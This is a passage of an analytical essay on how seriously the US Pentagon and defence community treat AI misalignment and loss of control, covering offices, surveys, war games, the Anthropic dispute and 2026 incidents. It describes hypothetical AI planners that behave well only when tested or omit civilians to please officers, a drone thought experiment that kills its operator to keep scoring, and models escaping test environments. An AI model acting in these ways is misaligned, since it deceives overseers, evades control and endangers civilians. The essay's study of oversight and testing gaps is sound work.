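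In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said that the office's mission and existing programmes would stay the same (Military AI, *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'*, 2026). The office also redesigned its website. Experts urged the Pentagon to publish the kind of information the CDAO used to supply (Vincent, *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). Until it does, outsiders will find it hard to learn whether anyone has filled the seven empty posts.

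### The committee on AGI

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) required the secretary to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026, to prepare policy for AGI. Its thirteen required members are senior officials, including the deputy secretary, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, the second-ranking officers of the services, four under secretaries and the head of the CDAO. The director of the Pentagon's independent testing office is not on the list, though the secretary may add people. The committee must meet at least once every three months.

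The Pentagon does not seem to have announced that the committee exists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) appeared six days after the deadline and describes only what the law directs. In May, Cameron Stanley, who heads the CDAO and is therefore a committee member by law, submitted a *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) to a House subcommittee. It describes the department's AI projects at length but does not mention the committee.

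That omission is slightly odd, because Stanley was addressing the Congress that had ordered the committee about five months earlier. But internal committees often meet without a press release, and this one doesn't need to announce its members, since the law names them by office. It may well have met several times. The deputy secretary must publish the unclassified part of the committee's January 2027 report, which should soon settle the question.

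That report could come close to addressing how humans would keep control of AI. The committee must assess, among other things, how advanced AI would affect commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence". A thorough assessment would have to consider a system that resists being overridden, though the committee could give a perfunctory one that describes only the off switch.

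At least one interested senator was concerned mainly with China. In March 2026 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Hegseth for a briefing within 60 days on plans for the committee. His letter, in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), suggests six areas of study, all concerning China, including how to measure the gap between Chinese and American models and how to find secret Chinese data centres. Another is whether AI could rapidly improve itself, the process that Yudkowsky and others feared would put AI out of human reach. Banks asks whether it could give one country a lasting lead.

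In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed something much closer to a staff for the problem. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would create an AGI Preparedness Initiative under the CDAO. The initiative would have to define levels of AGI by abilities that include "model autonomy" and "strategic deception", run war games on AI crises, and write plans for responding to them. The CDAO would set hiring standards that cover expertise in AI safety and alignment research, and would have to tell Congress every year how many posts it had filled, which seems sensible given GAO's findings.

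Harrigan's amendment would also have every general and admiral learn about "safety, alignment, and control challenges". But most of it is about China and weapons to counter enemy AI, and it would have the CDAO consider a highly secure government project to build AGI. Members of Congress offer hundreds of amendments to each defence bill, and most never become law. The amendment shows that somebody in Congress knows what an office for this risk would need, but not that the Pentagon has one.

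### What DARPA tests

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, has for years funded research on whether AI can be trusted. Three recent programmes address different parts of the question.

Researchers in the AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) programme are looking for mathematical methods that could guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do. At present, engineers mostly test a model on many examples and hope it behaves the same way on others. The ASIMOV programme develops benchmarks for the ethics of autonomous weapons. Its researchers try to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a machine is to handle it.

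The third programme, SABER, deals with enemy attacks on AI. DARPA notes on its programme page, *SABER*, that much earlier work dealt with natural causes of error, such as a change in the surroundings. Researchers have shown in laboratories that an attacker can fool AI, for instance by slightly altering an object so that a camera system misidentifies it. But those researchers usually had full access to the model and its data, and DARPA says the results may not reflect how well such attacks would work in a real operation. SABER is therefore meant to build a team that attacks the military's own AI under realistic conditions.

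SABER does not cover language models. When a prospective contractor asked about them, DARPA replied in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that the focus was on "discriminative AI", which sorts things into categories, such as lorries and missile launchers. These systems can make mistakes, and an enemy can cause them to, but they don't form plans. The models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial AI, can write plans and carry out long tasks, and they are the ones whose aims might matter.

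SABER's team might discover that an enemy could hide a launcher from the strike planner's image recognition. An ASIMOV benchmark might include a building with a family on the second floor, and a planner that left them out would score badly. But if the planner detected that it was being tested, it could include the family then and omit them in real use. AIQ is the most promising of the three in principle, because a mathematical guarantee would hold whether or not the planner was being observed. AIQ is about performance rather than aims, though, and nobody yet knows how to prove such a guarantee about the aims of a large language model.

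All three deal mainly with reliability, ethics or enemy attack, so they would help with misalignment only where it shows up in tests. In July 2025 the White House proposed a programme on interpreting and controlling AI, which would address misalignment more directly because researchers who could read a model's objectives from its inner workings would not have to rely on its good behaviour.

### The independent testers

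DARPA develops methods but does not decide whether a weapon is ready. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation comes closest to doing that. Congress created the office in 1983 because it did not trust the services to report honestly on weapons they wanted to buy. The office oversees tests under realistic conditions and reports to both the secretary and Congress.

In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support, to save money and remove what he considered duplicated work. His argument has some merit, since the services run most of the tests themselves and the director's staff mainly review their plans and results. But that review is the independent part of the process. A service that wants to use its AI planner soon has a reason to choose easy tests, and the office now has about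 half as many people who could object.

Congress responded cautiously. According to the Congressional Research Service, the fiscal 2026 defence act requires the secretary to make a formal certification to Congress before eliminating certain cyber "red teams", groups that attack American systems to find their weaknesses. The rule protects people who could learn to probe AI models for bad behaviour. It doesn't restore the testing office, which now also faces the proposed budget cut.

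### Set beside GenAI.mil

The Pentagon's budget has no single line for AI safety, so posts and users are easier to compare than sums of money. These figures come from 2026:

| Adoption | Checking |
|---|---|
| Over 1.2 million GenAI.mil users in May | 3 of 10 Responsible AI posts filled in February |
| Over 60,000 AI agents deployed through GenAI.mil by May | 29 of 64 Responsible AI tasks unfinished in April |
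| Over 50,000 users of the Maven targeting system in May | 46 posts in the independent testing office after the 2025 cut |

The adoption figures are from Stanley, who also wrote that the department had trained more than 30,000 people through GenAI.mil, or about one user in forty. In July ExecutiveGov described a new GenAI.mil Task Force that sends technical experts to military units to help them use it, which shows that the department can find skilled people for AI when it wants to.

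Comparing the 60,000 agents with the three people in the Responsible AI Division is partly unfair, because the division is not supposed to watch the agents. Many of the agents also do routine work, such as searching the US legal code, and a sensible safety office would not assign a person to each one.

Maven began in 2017 as a project to spot objects in drone video and is now a system that commanders use to choose and coordinate targets. Stanley credits Maven and a related data platform with helping American forces strike more than 13,000 targets in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and with shortening targeting "from days into seconds". At that speed, an officer has little time to notice what a plan leaves out.

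In his statement, Stanley calls the GenAI.mil agents "responsible tools" but does not mention testing whether models pursue the right aims. He uses the word "alignment" once, about coordinating construction with the Department of Energy. The omission proves little about his private views, because he was asking a committee for support and had good reason to focus on successes. But it does suggest that he did not expect the committee to ask about such testing.

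Stanley's plans for computing power may matter more than any of the user figures. He wrote that the Pentagon intends to build national computing centres of more than 100 megawatts each to train "the largest, most complex foundational AI models" on classified data. If the Pentagon trained its own models, it would have to take over the safety testing that companies now do, or hire someone with the security clearances to do it. Stanley did not say who would do this testing, which is more than three people could handle.

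### Objections from both directions

One criticism of DARPA is that it uses unsolved problems to justify more funding, and SABER is a good example. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military researchers eye project to assess vulnerabilities of artificial intelligence*, the agency justified the project by saying that there was no known system for assessing the weaknesses of military AI already in use. The military could have stopped fielding such AI until there was one, but fielding continued while DARPA pursued a research programme.

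The criticism seems unfair to DARPA, which exists to work on unsolved problems and has no authority to stop the Army from using anything. By admitting the gap in public, DARPA also told outsiders something that the services had little reason to advertise. The criticism applies better to the department's leaders, who have paid for research into the danger but have not yet let it slow them down. They could read the same notice, and they went on to order faster deployment.

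Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argued in 2025 that talk of existential risk has displaced ordinary safety engineering. In fields such as nuclear power, engineers agree in advance how often a system may fail and must then show that it meets that standard. Khlaaf and West argued that AI companies and AI safety organisations have replaced these methods with vague terms of their own, and have used speculative dangers and a supposed arms race to justify the military use of unproven models.

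There is little sign of this displacement inside the Pentagon. CDAO officials blamed the council's lapse on other projects and the empty posts on a restructuring. Hegseth cut the testing office to save money. None of them had moved staff to work on human extinction, and the one body with AGI in its mandate has not shown publicly that it has met. The part of the criticism about the arms race fits better, since Hegseth's strategy accepts risks for the sake of speed, though the danger he cites is China rather than unfriendly AI.

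Much of the practical work would also be the same for both camps. Records of what a model was shown, testers independent of the buyer, and someone to monitor outputs would help against both a faulty sensor and a planner with the wrong aim. Ordinary safety engineering would not be enough for a system that can tell it is being tested. It would still be the place to start, because an office that does not know whether anyone will monitor its AI is not ready to look for deception.

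## What national security officials and officers say when asked

Belief is the first of the four degrees of seriousness, and an organisation chart is poor evidence of it, because people in an office with no safety staff may still worry a great deal about AI. Several researchers have therefore asked officials and officers directly, or put them in an imaginary crisis and watched what they did. Nearly all of these officials and officers are American.

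### Who answered the IST survey

The fullest answers come from a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 111 people who responded between April 30 and July 15, 2026. IST had invited 350 people, whom it found through professional contacts and other participants' suggestions. The survey had more than 70 questions, and IST offered $150 to anyone who finished it.

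Eighty-seven percent of respondents work or have worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They include retired generals, former under secretaries and intelligence officials. About 45 people, or 47% of those with government experience, have served in the Pentagon. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* that nearly half of all respondents have served there, but the share is closer to 41%.

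This was a convenience sample, meaning IST asked people it could reach instead of drawing names at random. People with little interest in AI are unlikely to spend up to 50 minutes answering questions about it, and 93% of the respondents had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. IST also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence before scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The answers may be sincere, but they probably overstate how much a typical colonel thinks about AI.

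IST published only combined answers, so outsiders cannot tell whether people from the Pentagon worried more or less than the diplomats did. The survey shows that experienced people in and around American defence believe in the risk, but not how common that belief is inside the Pentagon.

### A one-in-three chance of what?

The median respondent put the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years at 33%, and 87% of respondents put it at 10% or more. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, and answers clustered towards the two ends of that range.

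Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years (Mauro 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). That overstates the result, because someone who answers 33% thinks AI is twice as likely to stay under control as to escape it.

Respondents gave much lower figures for disaster. Twenty-six percent saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050. Most put the chance lower, typically between 1% and 5%. A majority thought the chance that AI would drive humanity extinct within 50 years was below 1%.

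Suppose one person answered 33% for loss of control and 3% for the catastrophe. To be consistent, that person must think that a loss of control in the next ten years has at most a one-in-eleven chance of leading to 10 million deaths by 2050. The chance is lower still if some of the 3% is for misuse, such as terrorists using AI to design a virus. The different time limits do not explain the gap, because the catastrophe estimate covers a longer period.

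The wording may explain much of it. "Outside human control" doesn't specify how many systems escape, for how long, or what harm they do. If an AI agent broke out of a test environment and engineers shut it down the next morning, that would literally count, though Stix and colleagues would call it a deviation, the mildest level on their scale. A respondent with that in mind could sensibly have answered 90%, and AI companies did disclose several escapes from test environments soon after the survey closed. Another who imagined a permanent loss of control over the world's computers might have answered 5%.

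The answers clustered at both ends, which could have happened because people read the question in these two ways or because they all read it alike and disagreed. Some certainly did disagree, since a few wrote that loss of control was relatively improbable and others called it one of the most serious and underrated risks.

The question format may also have affected the answers. Respondents could type any number for loss of control, but they chose from a list of ranges for the catastrophe. People often take the listed ranges as a hint about which answers are reasonable, so a list with an option below 1% may have led to lower answers than an empty box would have.

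The 33% is therefore good evidence that these people expect some AI to escape its operators' control, but much weaker evidence that they expect what Yudkowsky feared. The catastrophe figures are closer to his concern, though they include misuse. They are still worrying, since a quarter of the respondents thought AI had at least a one-in-ten chance of causing more than ten million deaths, roughly the number of soldiers killed in the First World War.

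### How many think the risk is too high

IST also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. It then compared each person's limit with their own estimate of the risk, an idea it took from the 1942 estimate of the odds that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. In the main result, 61% put the risk at or above their limit.

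That figure covers only the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions. The percentages correspond to these numbers of people:

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range | 25 | 45% | 23% |
| In the same range | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No concrete answer to both questions | 55 | – | 50% |

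The nine people who chose the same range for the risk and for their limit are hard to classify. Someone who chose "1% to under 5%" for both might think the risk is 1% and accept up to 4%, or think it is 4% and accept only 1%. According to a chart title in the IST report, most experts put the risk above their limit, but only 45% of the 56 did.

Some of the 25 respondents who put the risk above their limit probably did so because their limit was strict. The most common limit, which 35% of respondents chose, was below 1%, so an estimate of even 2% would exceed it. Another 24% said they were too uncertain to name a limit, which is a defensible answer and leaves open whether they would want anyone to slow down.

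About a quarter of respondents said that AI is already too dangerous. That is a striking number among people who have mostly spent their careers in government, at a time when the Pentagon's leaders were ordering faster deployment.

### Why misuse still came first

When respondents ranked the threats that AI poses to US national security, 72% put misuse by adversaries, such as for biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Disinformation came second at 51%. The option closest to loss of control was "humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems", which 39% chose. It tied with weaknesses in the cyber security of AI systems.

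That option describes passive loss of control, so respondents who feared an AI that deceives its operators had no obvious option to choose. Everyone also saw the options in the same order, which can lead more people to pick the ones near the top.

How officials rank threats also depends on more than how likely they think each one is. A police chief might expect an earthquake within ten years and still name burglary as the main threat, because the job is to catch burglars. National security officials are employed to deal with adversaries. When AI is misused, there is an adversary to identify and deter, but an AI with the wrong aims may have been bought from a trusted supplier and installed by their own colleagues.

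The ranking changed when IST asked about AI in the military. The top concern, which 62% of respondents put in their top three, was AI speeding up decisions beyond commanders' control. Autonomous weapons that kill without human approval came second, ahead of enemy AI eroding America's technological lead. Hegseth's strategy has roughly the opposite priorities, since the danger it describes is falling behind.

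The 42 people who answered the section on nuclear weapons most feared an accident. One described a false AI warning that rushes leaders into a launch during a crisis. This is mainly a reliability failure combined with haste. Misalignment came up mostly in written comments from what Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call a "smaller but insistent group". Some worried about AI with misaligned objectives, and others about not knowing which tasks AI had taken over or which human skills had declined as a result.

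### What they said about their own institutions

Respondents criticized the government more harshly than they criticized AI. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still." Many complained that senior officials lacked technical knowledge and depended on AI companies to tell them what the companies' products could do. Others wrote that the government had no independent way to check how AI systems behave before using them for critical military work. GAO's audit and the cuts to the Pentagon's testing office suggest that these complaints were justified.

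Several also wrote that nobody had a procedure for responding to signs that they were losing control of an AI. An analyst might notice that an AI planner keeps leaving out the same kind of building, but would have no rule for whom to tell or what finding would justify switching it off. IST also asked the 42 respondents who took the cyber security section whether operators could regain control of an AI that had exceeded its intended scope in cyberspace. None were highly confident, and about half said it depended entirely on how engineers had built the system.

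Yet respondents to the same survey also expressed plenty of impatience with caution. One wrote that leaders had "focused too much on the risk" and so held back innovation. About a quarter of the answers on what limits the military's use of AI cited slow purchasing, and one cited a culture that "confuses caution with control". These views are compatible with fear of losing control of AI, since an officer may want the Pentagon to buy software in weeks instead of years and still want it properly tested first.

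On the trade-off between speed and safety, 38% of respondents chose a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 2% strongly favoured speed. 10% would give priority to AI that is both general-purpose and highly autonomous, a fair description of the agents that Hegseth wants for campaign planning. 96% wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons.

Insiders' complaints are good evidence of a gap between belief and action, because they know the offices they describe and gain little by criticising them anonymously. But many are former officials, some of whom may be describing the Pentagon as it was when they left.

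### What officers trust

Serving officers have answered narrower questions, mostly about whether they would trust AI in war. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine short scenarios about a new AI technology in a large war. The scenarios varied nine features randomly and independently, including the system's purpose, its precision, how much control people kept, how many civilians died and which other countries had it. This let Lushenko estimate how much each feature raised or lowered trust.

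The Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* reports usable answers from nearly a hundred officers, who Lushenko cautions do not represent the US military. On a scale from 0 (strong distrust) to 1 (strong trust), fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59 and systems that shared control with people averaged 0.68. The most precise systems scored 0.70, and those that killed the most civilians scored 0.47.

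Lushenko (2024) writes in *Trust but verify*, a version of the same article for the Brookings Institution, that service members question the merits of working with machines. Some did, including one who wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." But 0.59 is above the middle of the scale, so on average the officers slightly trusted even weapons and other systems that ran without human control.

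Officers did not trust a system more when China or Russia also had it. This is weak evidence against the idea that fear of an enemy's AI makes officers overlook faults in their own, though an officer could distrust a system and still want it quickly because China has one. Officers did trust a system more when it was subject to international regulation, and when it contributed a lot to the mission.

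The experiment is about reliability. Lushenko defines trust as choosing to use a technology because one expects it to perform as intended. An officer who prefers shared control may be thinking of faulty sensors, or of who takes the blame for dead civilians. Nobody asked the officers whether the AI might have aims of its own. They could rate the approval-seeking strike planner as very trustworthy, since it has learned to produce the plans they like.

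*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested behaviour instead of opinion. In May 2025, 236 West Point cadets did a target identification task, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The cadets were less likely than similar members of the public to follow bad advice from the algorithm. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

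The result suggests that training can help officers overrule a machine, which is mildly encouraging about passive loss of control. It is less encouraging about a deceptive machine. A well-trained cadet can reject advice that conflicts with the picture on the screen, but won't see a conflict if the planner has left the family out of its summary. Kahn and colleagues also cite research in which people made more of these mistakes when the automation was almost always right, which is the position of an officer who has approved two hundred good plans.

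### Rehearsing a loss of control

An exercise can show whether officials would know what to do, which they may not know themselves until they try. RAND, a research organisation that has advised the US military since the 1940s, ran one called Robot Insurgency four times in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise, in which players spent two hours in the roles of the president's most senior national security advisers.

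In the first half, a cyber attack turned vehicles, drones and robots against people and damaged water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were AI agents outside anyone's control. The agents had spread around the world and were taking over factories, for reasons nobody understood.

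Players found that almost everything depended on identifying the attacker. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter or forestall a move on Taiwan. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before it spread further. They could hardly do both, and in the first half of the game they had to advise the president without knowing which response was right. Some later wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance for this problem.

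The players also thought the government had little ability to shut down selected machines, did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, and would need AI companies' help to study the rogue agents. Ideas for fighting back ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. According to Smith and colleagues, players indicated that the United States had not done the thinking needed to write a plan, let alone built the means to carry one out.

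The exercise is evidence about how prepared officials are, not about whether they believe in the risk, because RAND put the rogue AI in the scenario and told the players it was real. Only 17 of the 50 players worked or had worked in government, and most of those were civilians. One of the four runs had only one government player. RAND also started the project itself and paid for it partly with gifts from donors who fund work on AI risk, though it says donors have no influence over its findings. If the Pentagon had commissioned the games, they would count towards the third degree of seriousness. Because it didn't, they show mainly that some officials were willing to spend an afternoon on the subject.

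RAND's team ran 52 exercises on AGI crises in about a year, using nine scenarios, according to Girven, who writes about the project. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes another exercise, in which players received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI company and then saw signs of foreign interference. The designers of these exercises evidently expect that a misaligned AI and a foreign attack would be hard to tell apart at first.

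### What commanders say in public

Individual commanders have occasionally described something close to unfriendly AI. In July 2017 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators that the military should keep to the ethical rules of war to avoid unleashing robots it could not control. He was arguing that people should keep deciding whom to kill, so he may have been talking about delegating that decision to machines more than about misaligned goals. The current vice chairman is one of the two officials whom Congress has put in charge of the committee on AGI.

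Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave a much more exact account of misalignment at a London conference in May 2023. He said a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites had killed its operator, who sometimes refused it permission to strike. When trainers penalised it for that, he said, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and had been describing a thought experiment, though he still considered the outcome plausible.

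Whether the simulation took place hardly matters for the question of belief, though many people dismissed the story after the retraction. The drone reasons like the car-painting AI in Yudkowsky's factory, and the officer responsible for testing the Air Force's AI knew that argument and took it seriously.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who once ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, signed the foreword to the IST survey with the institute's chief executive, Philip Reiner. They write that experts are still divided over whether anyone would notice a loss of control in time. They recommend building the capacity to test AI, inside and outside government, instead of putting more resources into the race for capability.

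Other retired generals are more relaxed. Mark Milley, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt in 2024 that soldiers "could sip coffee in their offices" while AI managed robotic war machines. Lushenko quotes this as an example of leaders assuming that troops will trust AI. He also counts David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, among writers who think that having moral scruples about new weapons means giving up military advantage. Milley's description leaves out misalignment and Deptula's complaint is about ethics, so neither is really arguing that misalignment is impossible.

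A commander's statement shows what one person was willing to say in public. Serving officers usually speak within official policy, and Hamilton's experience would discourage others from departing from it. Retired officers can speak freely, but they no longer command forces, and some work for companies that sell AI or for organisations that warn about it. Reporters are also far more likely to repeat a remark about killer robots than one about testing, so a collection of quotations would exaggerate how often generals think about unfriendly AI.

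### The policy community around the Pentagon

Loss of control has become a respectable subject at Washington's think tanks. *Sovereign Agents*, a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), is subtitled "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control". CNAS specialises in defence and is close to the Pentagon. Its listed experts include Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, and Robert Ashley, a retired general who once ran the Defense Intelligence Agency.

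People move between government and think tanks like CNAS, and they take their ideas with them. An officer who wants to raise the danger of unfriendly AI in a meeting can now cite a mainstream defence think tank instead of an internet forum. But CNAS doesn't write military policy, and the Pentagon can ignore it without consequence, so we can infer from its report what officials are likely to hear, but not what they believe.

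Foreign policy experts more widely expect little from governments until something goes wrong. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, only 5% of the experts expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI. More than 70% thought a serious accident was most likely to trigger change. They were talking about governments in general, but the US Air Force also waited for an accident when it kept flying nuclear-armed bombers until one crashed near Thule.

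## How the US defence establishment has acted in disputes and incidents

Officials reveal more about their priorities when they have to give something up than when they answer a survey. American defence officials faced such choices in 2026 when they quarrelled with a supplier, when AI models got out of their test environments, when a chatbot's mistake nearly led to a boarding at sea, and when AI companies made progress towards breaking common forms of encryption. The officials sometimes acted fast and made real sacrifices. But acting against a difficult supplier or a foreign spy is not evidence of concern about misalignment, so each case has to be judged by which danger they had in mind.

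### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The military put Claude to serious use, and Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) lists the capture of Venezuela's leader among the operations in which the military used such tools.

Anthropic and the Pentagon then failed to agree on terms. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, in line with Hegseth's January strategy. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Trump and Hegseth accused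 Anthropic of endangering national security in February 2026 and designated it a supply chain risk. The Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it for Pentagon work. The government had previously used such powers mainly against companies with ties to foreign rivals.

Anthropic objected to mass surveillance because of the potential for misuse, and to autonomous weapons mostly because of reliability. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said in a public statement in February that today's frontier models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that doing so would put soldiers and civilians at risk. Although Anthropic publishes a great deal of research on misalignment, it did not base its public case on that risk. The limit on autonomous weapons would still have helped against misalignment, because an officer who approves each strike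 can stop a weapon that is going after the wrong target, whether the cause is a bad sensor or a bad goal.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, that such surveillance was already illegal, and that no company would dictate its operational decisions. This position is respectable because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a commander cannot easily plan around software that may refuse a lawful order during a mission. It is weaker on fully autonomous weapons, which the law does not forbid. Directive 3000.09 permits them after a review, so "all lawful purposes" included one of the two uses that worried Anthropic.

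Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal designations, and the courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon on one designation. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products and called the designation "unlawful retaliation". On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). That ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

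Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it doing national security work that the department considered necessary and authorised by the contract. To the officer using it, such a model would look much like a misaligned one, because its design would make it quietly fail to do its job. The Pentagon took this possibility seriously enough to give up a model it had used in the field, which is the fourth degree of seriousness.

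The Pentagon feared what people at Anthropic might do to the model, and changing suppliers is a sensible remedy for that. It doesn't protect against a hidden tendency that arises by accident in training, because every large model goes through similar training and the replacement might have the same fault. The Pentagon could have built up its ability to test any supplier's model for hidden behaviour, which would have helped against both dangers. Instead, about two months after the designation, it announced its agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks, while its Responsible AI Division had seven posts to fill. Claude was also easier to give up because competitors were willing to take its place.

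If the judge in California was right about retaliation, fear of manipulation was at most part of the Pentagon's reason for acting. The appeals court's ruling concerned different legal rules, and it did not have to accept her view of the Pentagon's motives. Either way, the officials were responding to a company that had tried to restrict them.

The dispute may also make safety warnings harder to give. Engineers at another supplier might find that their model sometimes hides information from testers and want the military to stop using it for planning. They would have to consider whether the Pentagon would see this as a safety warning or as another company trying to set terms.

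### After the escapes of July and August

In July and August 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their models had acted outside the test environments meant to contain them. These incidents are a better test of whether defence officials take the risk of unfriendly AI seriously than the Anthropic dispute is, because the models had done things that nobody authorised, which is close to loss of control.

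Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, published by Defense One on August 5, that the White House and the companies were working on safety measures in secret. Lawmakers attacked the administration's AI strategy as "ad-hoc". The companies were also pitching ideas to keep receiving federal contracts. These pitches suggest that someone in government had at least raised the possibility of buying less, since companies rarely lobby to protect contracts that seem safe.

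Without the text, outsiders can't say whether the measures dealt with containing models, protecting them from theft or something else. There are decent reasons to keep such measures private. A published description of how a company monitors its models would help an attacker, and might also help a future model, because developers train models on public text. The lawmakers' complaint still has force, because if officials and companies settle each incident privately, neither is bound to do the same next time.

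The White House led this response. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a pause at GenAI.mil or any change to Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models. A company that loses control of a model in its own test environment is responsible for containing it, but the Pentagon is responsible if this happens on a military network.

A month before the incidents, Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the Pentagon's central AI office, had instead described the danger as people misusing AI models. Stassis (2026), in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*, reports that he was concerned about "cyber weapons" such as Anthropic's Mythos model, and said companies were responsible for being careful about the "weaponization potential" of what they release.

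The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, may have done more than anyone else in defence to hold back AI. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows them down. The administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". If accurate, this is some of the best evidence that anyone in the American defence establishment has held back AI because of what a model could do.

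VandeHei does not say why officials rejected those models, or whether the summer's incidents influenced them. The NSA specialises in codes and hacking, so their most likely worry is that criminals or foreign spies would use the models to attack networks. Some of the testing would also help guard against loss of control, because a model that is good at breaking into other people's computers is better equipped to escape from the ones it runs on. But an agency looking only for dangerous skills could approve a model that is mediocre at hacking but lies to its operators.

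### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that this was false.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises a CNN report based on accounts from four people familiar with the episode. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted communications and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. Aircraft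 were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and called off the operation. One source said the mistake "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

There is no official explanation, and neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. If it was an ordinary commercial chatbot, an analyst who put secret intercepts into it would have caused a leak as well as a false alarm.

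The episode was most likely a reliability failure. Feng quotes the technology site Ars Technica, which blamed "hallucination", the usual term for a model confidently making things up. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to the analyst. Both descriptions are fair, since the chatbot produced the error and the analyst passed it on. The second use of AI, to put the report in the usual format, may have done more harm than the first, because readers tend to assume that a report in that format is based on the usual work.

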